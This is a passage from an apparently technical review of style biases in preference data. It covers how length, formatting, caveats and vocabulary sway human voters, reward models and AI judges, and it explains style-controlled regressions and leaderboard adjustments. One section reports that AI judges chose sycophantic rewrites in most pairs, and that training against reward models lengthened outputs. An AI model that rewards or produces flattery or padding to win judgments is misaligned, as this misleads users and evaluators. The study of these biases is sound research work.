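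| Affirmative opening, such as "Sure" | 88.75% |
| Link | 87.25% |
| Emoji | 86.75% |
| Exclamation mark | 80.5% |
| List | 75.75% |

The quality of the models that wrote the answers can't explain this result. Removing a feature might occasionally make an answer worse, as when a user asked for a link, but this is unlikely to explain a win rate of almost 90% for bold text. Judges can also differ widely on the same pairs. FsfairX, a reward model trained on the RLHFlow pool, gave the emoji version a win rate of only 15%.

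GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and later AI judges differ from it and from one another. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models released in 2024 and 2025 on pairs with the same content, one version in Markdown and the other in plain prose. It also tested them on another 50 pairs, each containing an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. Each score in the table is the share of verdicts for the first option minus the share for the second, so zero means no overall preference.

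| AI judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Claude Sonnet 4's length score reflects a net six pairs out of 50, so the model may well be indifferent to length rather than averse to it. None of the five judges simply disliked long answers, since each chose a complete answer over a truncated copy of it at least 88% of the time.

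Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four AI judges. Thirty pairs are enough to make the gap between 57% and 97% convincing, but not the gap between 57% and 73%. Because the people and the AI judges saw the same pairs, this is direct evidence that some AI judges favor formatting much more than some people do.

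A similar pattern appears for citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that people and AI judges both favour answers with diverse citations, but AI judges favour them more strongly. Such answers had a win rate 5 to 8 percentage points higher with the four judges tested. A judge's ability also matters. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) finds that the small model Llama 3 8B was much more likely than Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 to reward answers made longer only by copied and pasted text.

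Length can substantially affect people's preferences. In *JudgmentBench*, the better output's win rate fell by 26.6 percentage points when the weaker output was the longer one. If being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, half of that fall, 13.3 points, reflects length or something that came with it in the original comparison. That is about 66% of the better output's original 20.3-point lead over chance.

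People also differ in their formatting preferences. Movva and colleagues let the effect of each feature vary between Community Alignment's annotators and found that the choice between paragraphs and bullet points divided them by far the most. They estimate that 18% of annotators preferred paragraphs, against the strong majority preference for lists. Two datasets of human judgments could therefore show different average formatting preferences because different people annotated them.

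### What the instructions ask for

UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval have the same kind of labeller, so something else must explain why length and bold text matter less in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the labellers were asked. UltraFeedback's labels come from the average of GPT-4's scores on four named qualities, including truthfulness, while the other sources recorded a general preference. A judge that has to rate truthfulness separately may give less weight to presentation.

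This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The two datasets have different prompts and answers, and UltraFeedback has no fixed reference answer. Only about 3% of UltraFeedback's answers contain bold text, so GPT-4 had few opportunities to reward bold text. Lists are common in UltraFeedback, and the gap in list use between preferred and rejected answers is 6.6 percentage points, almost as large as the 7.2 points among LMSYS-Arena's voters. If naming four qualities made GPT-4 disregard formatting in general, the gap for lists should have been smaller.

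Asking about a specific quality can change which answer is rated higher. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinical answers that ranked higher on overall preference tended to score lower on the safety-critical parts of a rubric, whether the case description was short or long. The preferred answers were also longer, so labels derived from the safety scores might favor length much less, or even favor shorter answers.

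In *Peering Through Preferences*, length had no visible effect. The answers that people preferred and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words, and for the AI judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the averages were 49.0 and 50.2. The answers may have varied too little in length for it to matter, because one small model, Alpaca-7B, wrote them all and the researchers capped each at 128 tokens. People and the AI judge also had the same guidelines, which covered accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and may have reduced the effect of length. The researchers attribute the contrast with earlier work to differences in set-up, and they caution that people may still prefer longer answers in general.

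In the same study, some annotators rated each answer alone, from 1 to 7, while others saw two answers and chose between them. *Peering Through Preferences* reports that the two methods gave different results in nearly 60% of comparisons, both for people and for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In most of these, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods picked opposite winners in about 14% of the human comparisons and 9% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Some of this is noise, since a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 63% of the time. In one example from the paper, annotators valued a denser answer under one method but not the other, so the choice of method may also change how much style matters.

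Changing an AI judge's instructions is easier because it can judge the same pairs again. Soumik found that telling Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its agreement with human labels by 7.3 percentage points on 400 pairs. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, the same instruction changed up to 16% of verdicts, while a variant designed to reduce length bias changed at most 3%. A few words about length may therefore have little effect on an AI judge's labels, at least when the answers are scientific and differ substantially in content.

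*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six sets of instructions, using the same judge, prompts and candidate answers. The simplest had the judge score one answer at a time. The most elaborate had it compare two answers, using detailed guidelines written for the task, and explain its decision. A chatbot trained on labels from the simplest instructions averaged 43.5 on five benchmarks, compared with 40.3 for the most elaborate and 34.0 without this training.

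He and colleagues conclude that simple instructions work better. They measured the trained chatbot and not the style of the preferred answers, so their result does not show whether detailed guidelines weaken the effect of formatting. Some of the benchmarks, including MT-Bench, use AI judges. If those judges give formatted answers higher scores, a chatbot that learned to use less formatting would lose points even if its answers were no worse.

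### Separating the causes

Public datasets rarely differ in just one of these respects. Length accounts for about half the predictable signal in SHP and a third in HH-RLHF's helpfulness half, but the two datasets also differ in their writers, their judges and the question asked. Comparing more datasets only partly separates these differences, because certain features tend to occur together. Projects with AI judges usually also have written scoring standards and a chosen set of models, while public websites give voters no standards and don't control the prompts.

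An experiment could separate the causes by giving the same pairs to different labellers under different instructions. For example, crowdworkers and an AI judge could each judge every pair twice, with a fresh set of crowdworkers the second time. One version would ask only which answer is better, and the other would ask for scores on four named qualities. The results could then go into one regression:

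log-odds that A wins = (a + b × judge + c × instructions + d × judge × instructions) × length difference

Here "judge" is 0 for crowdworkers and 1 for the AI judge, and "instructions" is 0 for the general question and 1 for the named qualities. The number a is the effect of length among crowdworkers who answer the general question. That effect changes by b with the AI judge and by c when crowdworkers score named qualities, and d is how much the change due to the instructions differs for the AI judge.

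All four combinations contain the same pairs, so b, c and d can't come from differences in the answers, but they could still reflect something other than a preference for length. If longer answers are more accurate and the AI judge gives more weight to accuracy, b will be positive even if length itself doesn't affect the judge's choices. Adding pairs edited to differ only in length would help show whether it does. Repeating the experiment with answers from a single model and then from a varied pool would measure the effect of the answers' source.

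Media bias researchers have met the same problem. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) notes that earlier studies found different labels under different guidelines, but none kept the articles, interface and annotators constant. The study assigns annotators different definitions of bias for the same articles and tests whether the definition affects the ratings more than the annotators' political orientation and attitudes to gender do.

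For the comparison between people and AI judges, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a statistical method. They treat an AI judge's score for an answer, or for a pair, as a rescaled human score plus adjustments for features such as length:

AI score = β × human score + γ × features

Maia Polo and colleagues cannot observe the human score directly, so they start from the AI judge. They estimate the probability of each possible verdict, convert those probabilities into a score, and use it and the features to predict the human labels. If γ for length is zero, the judge and people treat length alike. If it is positive, the judge rewards length more than people do, even if people also like it. For this reason, they argue that corrections to AI judges should be relative to human preferences. Removing a judge's whole preference for length, when people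 share part of it, could make its labels less like human labels.

Several studies have run parts of the full experiment. Curci and colleagues changed the answers but kept the prompts and the labelling rule. Driss and colleagues changed the judge by having Gemini 3 Flash relabel Arena votes, and He and colleagues changed the instructions. *Peering Through Preferences* comes closest to the complete version, with people and an AI judge assessing answers under two forms of the question. It found almost no effect of length in any of the four combinations, except that the few answers GPT-3.5 Turbo rated 2 out of 7 were shorter than the rest. But the answers were short and all came from one model, so the study was unlikely to show how labellers and instructions change the effect of length. The same design with longer answers from many models would be a much better test.

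## How can style be held constant when datasets are compared?

An apparent conflict about caveats, such as warnings or admissions of doubt, may really be about length, because caveats take up space.

Imagine two sources, A and B, in which exactly one answer in each pair has caveats, and that answer is the longer one in 80% of pairs. Caveats have no effect of their own. A's labellers pick the longer answer 70% of the time, and B's pick the shorter one 70% of the time. The win rates of the caveated answers are then

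A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

B: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%

The two sources appear to disagree about caveats, but they disagree about length. If the two answers were equally long, labellers in both sources would choose the one with caveats half the time.

In two other sources, C and D, the caveated answer is again the longer one in 80% of pairs, but both groups of labellers prefer longer answers. Being longer gives an answer a lead of 0.85 log-odds (the unit of the score gap in the Bradley–Terry model), which corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. Caveats add 0.85 in C and subtract 0.85 in D. This time the labellers disagree about caveats, and they still disagree when the two answers are equally long.

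| Source | Caveated answer wins when longer | When shorter | In all pairs | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 62% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| C | 85% | 50% | 78% | 70% |
| D | 50% | 15% | 43% | 30% |

Length effects of this size are realistic. *BA-DPO* estimates the advantage of a markedly longer answer in MultiPref at 0.99 log-odds. Researchers have four main ways to estimate the last column from real data.

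### Adding style to the regression

Style control became widely known through a ranking of chatbots. In 2024 LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, wanted to know how much of a chatbot's rank came from its presentation. The site's ordinary ranking fits a Bradley–Terry model with one strength for each chatbot. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style terms to it:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

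Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style attribute, and each γ is the weight that the regression estimates for it. The attributes are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS then rescales each z so that the weights are comparable. Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it proportional, so a 20-token gap gives a z of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

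To compare datasets, researchers can replace the chatbots' strengths with the feature they want to study and fit the regression to each source:

log-odds that A wins = α + βf + γz

f is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they don't differ. The constant α accounts for any tendency to pick the first answer, and β is the effect of the feature when the answers are equally long. In the worked example, β is 0 in sources A and B, 0.85 in C and −0.85 in D.

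The comparison only makes sense if f means the same thing in every source. For 10,000 random pairs per dataset, Movva and colleagues had one language model, GPT-5 mini, mark which answer showed each feature more. They left out any dataset in which a feature occurred in fewer than 5% of pairs. They controlled for length using the raw difference in word count, not the proportional difference.

There are two common ways to turn the regression result into a win rate. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), which compares methods of steering a model's answers, uses the predicted win rate for two answers of equal length. Its adjusted win rates were within six points of the raw ones and never changed the winner, even on two datasets where one method's answers were much longer. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) keeps each pair's actual length gap and calculates how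 much the predicted win rate changes when the feature switches from one answer to the other. Movva and colleagues do much the same. In source C, moving the caveats from one answer to the other changes the win rate by 40 points at equal length, from 30% to 70%, but by 35 points at the actual lengths. Figures from the two calculations therefore shouldn't be compared with each other.

Controlling for one attribute but not a related one can mislead. When LMSYS controlled only for formatting, the coefficient on lists was 0.111. Adding length to the regression reduced it to 0.031, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

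*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether style control can cancel the effect of a deliberate change in style. Llama 3.1 70B answered 500 difficult prompts under different instructions about how to write, and GPT-4 Turbo judged its answers against those of a fixed opponent.

| Instruction to the model | Score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|
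| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much Markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 |

Asking for detail raised the raw score by nine points, and style control removed the whole gain. The Markdown version's raw score was about the same as the plain version's, but its controlled score was seven points lower. Heavy formatting may have made the answers worse, or the regression may have subtracted more than the formatting added.

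The formula assumes that length has the same effect on every prompt in a source and that log-odds rise in a straight line with z. A benefit from length that grows and then shrinks, as in PARIKSHA, breaks the second assumption. The data must also include some pairs in which the caveated answer is shorter. If it were always longer by the same proportion, no amount of data could separate β from γ. Finally, the method treats length as presentation, although LMSYS warns that additions such as a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better.

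### Comparing answers of similar length

A second method doesn't require fitting a straight line. Researchers keep only the pairs in which the two answers are about equally long, and compare the feature's win rate across sources. They can also use all the pairs by sorting them into bands by length difference, such as pairs in which the caveated answer is 50 to 100 words longer, and averaging the bands' win rates for each source.

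That average must use the same weights for both sources. In the worked example, the two bands are "caveated answer longer" and "caveated answer shorter". Weighting them by how common they are, 80% and 20%, returns the raw rates of 62% and 38%. Equal weights give 50% in both A and B.

The method assumes that length differences within a band are too small to matter. This is more plausible for narrow bands, but they contain fewer pairs. For example, *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares two methods of answering questions from retrieved documents. On materials science, one method won 58.9% of all pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.5% to 66.8%. Among pairs within 200 characters of each other, it won 56.1%, with an interval of 46.4% to 65.2%. The estimate changed little, but the second interval includes 50%, so it doesn't rule out a tie.

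Pairs of similar length may also be unusual. On the same study's computer science questions, the win rate was close to 50% in bands of 100 and 150 characters but dropped to 44.8% in a band of 50, where most answers were too short to differ much in structure. A dataset's equal-length pairs could likewise be mostly quick factual questions, for which caveats matter less.

Some comparisons have almost no overlap in length. Singhal and colleagues compared a model's outputs before and after training against a reward model, grouping them into length bands of 20 tokens. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, which suggests that nearly all the gain came from length. However, the average output had grown from 100 to 230 tokens, so few bands contained many outputs from both before and after training. The conclusion held when they repeated the analysis with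 a more restrained version of the training, which gave better overlap because outputs averaged 120 tokens. The reward then rose by 0.20 overall and by 0.03 within bands.

### Balancing longer and shorter winners

A third method discards pairs until length no longer predicts the label. Singhal and colleagues sort pairs by length difference into bins of 10 tokens. If the winner is 20 tokens longer more often than the loser is, they randomly remove pairs with the longer winner until the two counts match, and they repeat this for every bin. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) uses a similar procedure and reports that finer bins remove more of the length bias. Both balance data to train reward models, but the same procedure can serve as a diagnostic. If a feature still predicts the winner in the balanced pairs, length alone can't explain its effect.

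Balancing does not require a formula for the effect of length, but it discards data. If the longer answer wins in a share a of pairs, where a is above one half, at most a fraction 2(1 − a) of the pairs can be kept. If the longer answer wins in 70% of pairs, at most 60% can be kept, and fewer if shorter answers win more often in some bins.

Balancing leaves 60 of every 100 pairs in source A, and the caveated answer wins 30 of them. The result is the same in B, so the false conflict disappears. In C and D, the caveated answer wins 66% and 39% of the balanced pairs. Balancing correctly shows that C and D conflict, but the gap is 27 points, compared with 40 at equal length.

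The labels used for balancing already reflect the caveats. The longer answer wins 78% of the time in C and 57% in D, even though both groups like length equally, because the longer answer usually has caveats and the two groups react to them in opposite ways. Forcing both rates to 50% therefore removes part of the effect of caveats along with the effect of length. Balanced win rates can help show whether a conflict exists, but they measure its size poorly. A regression fitted to the balanced pairs still gives the correct β for caveats.

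### Editing one attribute at a time

The first three methods work with whatever answers a dataset happens to contain. Controlled pairs are new: an editor, usually a language model, rewrites an answer to change one attribute, and labellers compare the two versions. The most detailed example is a paper from the ICLR 2026 conference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five attributes:

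- length, in the sense of wordiness
- structure, such as a numbered list
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones

They used 100 questions for each attribute. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Most of the vagueness questions were about research on language technology, where a good answer has to be specific.

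GPT-4o wrote an answer to each question and then rewrote it to increase the attribute. Comparing these two versions would be unfair, because rewriting can also correct errors or change the tone. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the second version to remove the attribute, and the comparison is between the second and third versions, which are both rewrites.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For four of the attributes, the judges were online workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, who each judged at most three pairs per attribute. Three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions needed expertise. Four reward models and three AI judges assessed the same pairs. The reward models had all been trained on Skywork, a public pool of several preference datasets.

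Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with more of the attribute. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which a model and the human majority choose differently.

People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models chose it in 60.1% on average. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often. The AI judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the more sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

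Two judges can have similar skews and still disagree on individual pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models' skew was close to people's, yet they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both chose at random.

The samples are small. Only 89 length pairs remained after ties and split votes were removed, so the human figure of 33.7% has a margin of error of about ten points. That is precise enough to show that these people preferred the shorter versions, but not to detect a modest difference between two groups of labellers.

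Jargon looks mildly attractive in ordinary preference data but strongly unattractive in the controlled pairs. In 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features in natural data often come with other qualities, whereas editing isolates them and makes them easier to notice. Expertise is a plausible example, since an expert's answer may contain both technical terms and better information. The two sets of pairs also had different questions and labellers, which may explain some of the difference.

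Controlled pairs rest on the assumption that the editor changed only one thing. The paper's example of a longer answer shows how hard this is. The short version says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long version is wordier, but it also adds advice (at least 30 minutes a day) and jargon ("cortisol"). An editor told to lengthen an answer without changing anything else will usually produce padding, and someone who dislikes padding may still prefer longer answers that contain more information.

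To compare two sources in this way, researchers would recruit and instruct two groups of labellers, each following one source's procedure, and show both groups the same edited pairs. This would be the most direct test of whether the groups have different tastes. It can't show how much a taste for an attribute contributed to the labels already in a dataset, because that also depends on how often the original answers differed in that attribute.

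### What can happen to a conflict

When length is held constant, an apparent conflict between sources can vanish, shrink or persist, and a hidden one can appear. The table adds two more pairs of sources to the worked example. As before, the caveated answer is longer in 80% of answer pairs. Effects are in log-odds, with the first source's figure listed first.

| Sources | Effect of being longer | Effect of caveats | Raw win rates | At equal length | Verdict |
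|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.85 / −0.85 | 0 / 0 | 62% / 38% | 50% / 50% | Vanishes |
| E and F | +0.85 / −0.85 | +0.30 / −0.30 | 68% / 32% | 57% / 43% | Shrinks |
| C and D | +0.85 / +0.85 | +0.85 / −0.85 | 78% / 43% | 70% / 30% | Persists |
| G and H | +0.85 / −0.85 | −0.50 / +0.50 | 51% / 49% | 38% / 62% | Appears |

The disagreement between G and H is the easiest to overlook. G's labellers dislike caveats but like the length that comes with them, and H's labellers have the opposite preferences. The two effects nearly cancel in each source, so the raw win rates look almost identical. A researcher who applied style control only to features with a visible conflict would miss the disagreement.

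The gap between C and D grows from 35 to 40 points after controlling for length, which can happen even if length hid none of their conflict. The curve from log-odds to win rate is S-shaped, so the same 0.85 log-odds changes the win rate less when length has already pushed it away from 50%. A small increase after control is weak evidence for any conclusion, and comparing effects in log-odds reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

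### Testing the difference between two sources

Real estimates contain noise, so the verdict needs a test. The usual approach is to put both sources into one regression and let every effect differ between them:

log-odds that A wins = α + βf + γz + s(α′ + δf + ηz)

The variable s is 0 for pairs from the first source and 1 for pairs from the second. At equal length, the effect of caveats is β in the first source and β + δ in the second, so the source-by-feature interaction, δ, is the difference between the two effects.

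The term η allows the effect of length to differ between sources, and omitting it can make the comparison misleading. If the regression fits a single length effect for sources A and B, their opposite preferences for length cancel and the estimated effect is zero. The regression then attributes the whole difference between the sources to caveats and predicts win rates of 62% and 38%, the same as without style control.

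With 1,000 pairs from each source, the 95% confidence interval for δ would run from about −1.96 to −1.44 for C and D. The interval excludes zero, so the two sources differ in how they treat caveats. But it would also exclude zero if the effects had the same direction and differed only in strength. Establishing a conflict requires that the two effects, β and β + δ, have opposite signs and that each have an interval that excludes zero.

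Finding that a feature is significant in one source but not in the other is no substitute for testing the interaction. If the effect is 0.25 in one source and 0.15 in the other, each with a margin of error of 0.20, only the first is significant. But the difference between them is 0.10 with a margin of error of 0.28, which is too small to show that the sources differ.

An interval that includes zero is not enough to show that a conflict has vanished, because a very small dataset would pass that test too. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a guide to comparing human and AI judges by regression, describes a suitable standard. Researchers choose a range of effects too small to matter, then call two judges equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside that range. One common range is −0.18 to 0.18 log-odds, or win rates of about 45.5% to 54.5%.

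With 1,000 pairs each from sources A and B, the interval would be roughly −0.24 to 0.24 even if the estimate were exactly zero, which is too wide to conclude that the conflict is gone. About 2,000 pairs from each source would narrow it to ±0.17, which is just narrow enough.

These calculations treat every pair as independent, which is often wrong for real data. MultiPref has four judgements of each of its 10,461 comparisons, and those comparisons share 5,323 prompts. Counting each judgement as independent evidence would make the intervals too narrow. One remedy is the bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the data and uses the spread of the results as the interval. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* draws 1,000 resamples of individual examples and refits the regression each time. For MultiPref, resampling whole prompts with all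 their judgements would be safer.

The number of tests also matters. Movva and colleagues plot twelve features across five datasets, which allows up to 120 pairwise comparisons. If none of the differences were real, about six of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero by chance.

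## Do voters on different platforms reward the same presentation?

Several public voting sites have fitted nearly the same style-controlled regression to their votes. Every overall estimate for length is positive, although one is too uncertain to rule out zero. The estimates for formatting are less consistent across sites, and the effects of both length and formatting change with the task.

### LMArena's estimates from 2024

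In its August 2024 analysis, LMSYS estimated a length coefficient of 0.249 log-odds per standard deviation. Between two equally strong chatbots, an answer one standard deviation longer relative to its rival had 28% higher odds of winning, or a 56% chance. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019) each correspond to 2–3% higher odds.

As with lists, removing length from the regression raised the coefficients for bold text and headers, to 0.056 and 0.044 respectively. Removing formatting raised the length coefficient only to 0.267, so formatting explained little of the preference for longer responses.

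Style control moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Both chatbots are now obsolete, but *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the style-controlled ranking has been LMArena's default view since May 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the method to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds.

Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, images, search and documents. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site made an exception for chatbots that search the web, making the ranking without style control the default because style had different effects in search than in chat.

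### Bold text and varied vocabulary in French votes

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 decisive votes (excluding ties) from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They ranked 116 models and measured only the text that voters could see when voting.

Their first regression included five formatting features. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

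| Feature | Alone in the regression | With the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% |

Every estimate shrinks when the others join it, because the features tend to occur together. An answer with headers usually has bold text and lists too, so a regression that includes only headers credits them with part of the effect of everything else. With two standardized features whose correlation is ρ, the first feature's coefficient when it is alone in a linear regression is

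b₁ + ρb₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the coefficients when both are included. If each adds 0.10 log-odds and ρ is 0.7, each appears to add 0.17 when alone. Logistic regression behaves in much the same way when effects are small.

The left-hand column therefore counts the shared part repeatedly. For an answer one standard deviation ahead on all five features, multiplying the separate estimates would give 107% higher odds of winning, compared with 44% from the joint estimates.

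Joint estimates are less precise when bold text and headers are closely related, because fewer pairs have one answer with more bold text but not more headers, and only those pairs can separate the two effects. A correlation of 0.7 makes each coefficient's standard error 1.4 times as large as it would be if the features were unrelated. Zilinskas and colleagues advise against reading either column as a feature's own contribution.

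They then added length and several measures of language, which left 127,092 votes with complete data. On those votes, the estimate for bold text fell from 20.4% to 11.0%. The estimate was 6.8% for headers and 8.3% for length. The estimate for lists was 1.7%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Vocabulary variety had the largest positive estimate, at 16.8%. Zilinskas and colleagues measured it as the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window, so it barely depends on the answer's length. The estimate stayed positive when they excluded common French function words and when they excluded capitalized words, a rough way to remove names. It might still reflect specialized content rather than a rich style.

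The 8.3% for length probably understates how much these voters favour longer answers. Length had the largest coefficient when the regression included only length and formatting, but that coefficient shrank substantially once the language measures were added. One of those measures is the share of different words in the whole answer, which falls as an answer gets longer because words repeat. Its estimate of −26.3% therefore partly reflects length. LMArena's regression has no such measure, so its 28% isn't directly comparable with Compar:IA's 8.3%.

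The models' writing habits also affect the estimates. When Zilinskas and colleagues left out the term for each model's strength, the estimate for bold text rose from 11.0% to 29.1% and the one for vocabulary variety from 16.8% to 32.3%. The more popular models evidently use more of both. Researchers can't adjust for model strength in a dataset that doesn't record which model wrote each answer, so they can only estimate the larger figures.

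### Where French voters' tastes change

Compar:IA's average effect of length combines a strong effect among short answers with a weak one among long answers. When answers were shorter than the median of 691 tokens, one standard deviation more length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% higher odds when they were longer. A site with shorter answers could therefore show a stronger preference for length even if it had the same voters.

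Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. In the full regression, its estimate was 15.8% when voters had asked one question and 3.1% when they had asked several. The estimate for vocabulary variety fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Bold text may matter more after one question because it helps voters find the main points of an answer when they have little else to judge by. But voters choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may also differ in who voted and what they asked.

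Zilinskas and colleagues sorted prompts by task type using an unvalidated keyword list. In a regression with formatting alone, the estimate for bold text was positive in all nine task types except translation, where it was −11.8% with an interval that includes zero. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning in programming tasks and 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks, which helps explain why the overall estimate for code blocks is close to zero.

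### Adjusted rankings and external benchmarks

Controlling for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, which writes heavily formatted responses, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard applies its own control for length and formatting by default. On 27 July 2026, GPT-5.3 was first with that control and 47th without it.

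If style control removed a bias but kept the differences in the models' ability, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that don't rely on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They also compared Compar:IA's rankings with LMArena's. The table shows some of the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

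| External ranking | Models | Unadjusted | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LMArena, unadjusted | 49 | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.710 |
| LMArena in French, style-controlled | 40 | 0.701 | 0.773 | 0.693 |

Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but the interval for each change includes zero. The seven drops are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because the comparisons use the same votes and many of the same models. The full adjustment lowered six of the seven correlations. GPT-5.3 is not among the models matched to the Epoch index, so that comparison can't show whether its large rise was justified.

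These results are no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures ability better. Better models may also organize their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some of what makes them good. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Huang and colleagues ran a smaller check in RSI Arena, comparing ten chatbots' progress on 12 benchmarks with their ratings from human voters. The rank correlation was 0.73 with unadjusted ratings and 0.72 with style-controlled ratings.

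### Two rounds of voting in RSI Arena

For RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model in autumn 2026. Visitors compared the chatbots online and at a conference on language models in San Francisco. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and trained it further before a second round of voting. Huang and colleagues fitted LMArena's formula to 795 votes from the first round and 1,096 from the second. Brackets show 95% intervals.

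| Feature | LMArena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Neither the rise in the length coefficient nor the fall in the bold text coefficient between rounds is clear evidence that voters' tastes changed. The length coefficient rose by 0.225, but the published intervals imply a margin of error of about 0.26 for that change. The fall for bold text is about as uncertain.

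The evidence of a difference between sites is stronger for lists. Both of RSI Arena's intervals for lists lie above LMArena's estimate of 0.031. The difference could be due to the voters, but the chatbots and questions differed too.

The sum of the four coefficients, 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, is steadier than the individual coefficients. With a sum of that size, an answer one standard deviation ahead on every feature would have about a two-in-three chance of beating an equally strong chatbot's answer. LMArena's coefficients add up to 0.32, which gives a 58% chance. The votes are better evidence of how much people favour long, formatted answers overall than of which features they like.

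The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, even though the length coefficient in the first round was uncertain. That is higher than the length agreement rates for WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD. Its win rate rose from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

The rate and the coefficient are compatible because the rate includes the effects of everything that comes with length. Chatbots that wrote short answers tended to have low ratings even after style control, so the regression attributes many of their losses to the chatbots themselves. It also attributes some of the longer answers' wins to lists and bold text. Part of that could still be an effect of length.

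Two chatbots with level style-controlled ratings can still get different results when voters compare them directly. NVIDIA had already released its own chatbot, built from the same base model as the one trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the second round, their style-controlled ratings were level, at 1,054 for NVIDIA's chatbot and 1,061 for the other. In 65 extra battles between them, NVIDIA's chatbot won 39 and lost 18. The ratings estimate how voters would choose if the answers had the same style, but these voters judged the answers as written, and some battles also included web search.

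### Researchers and scientific questions

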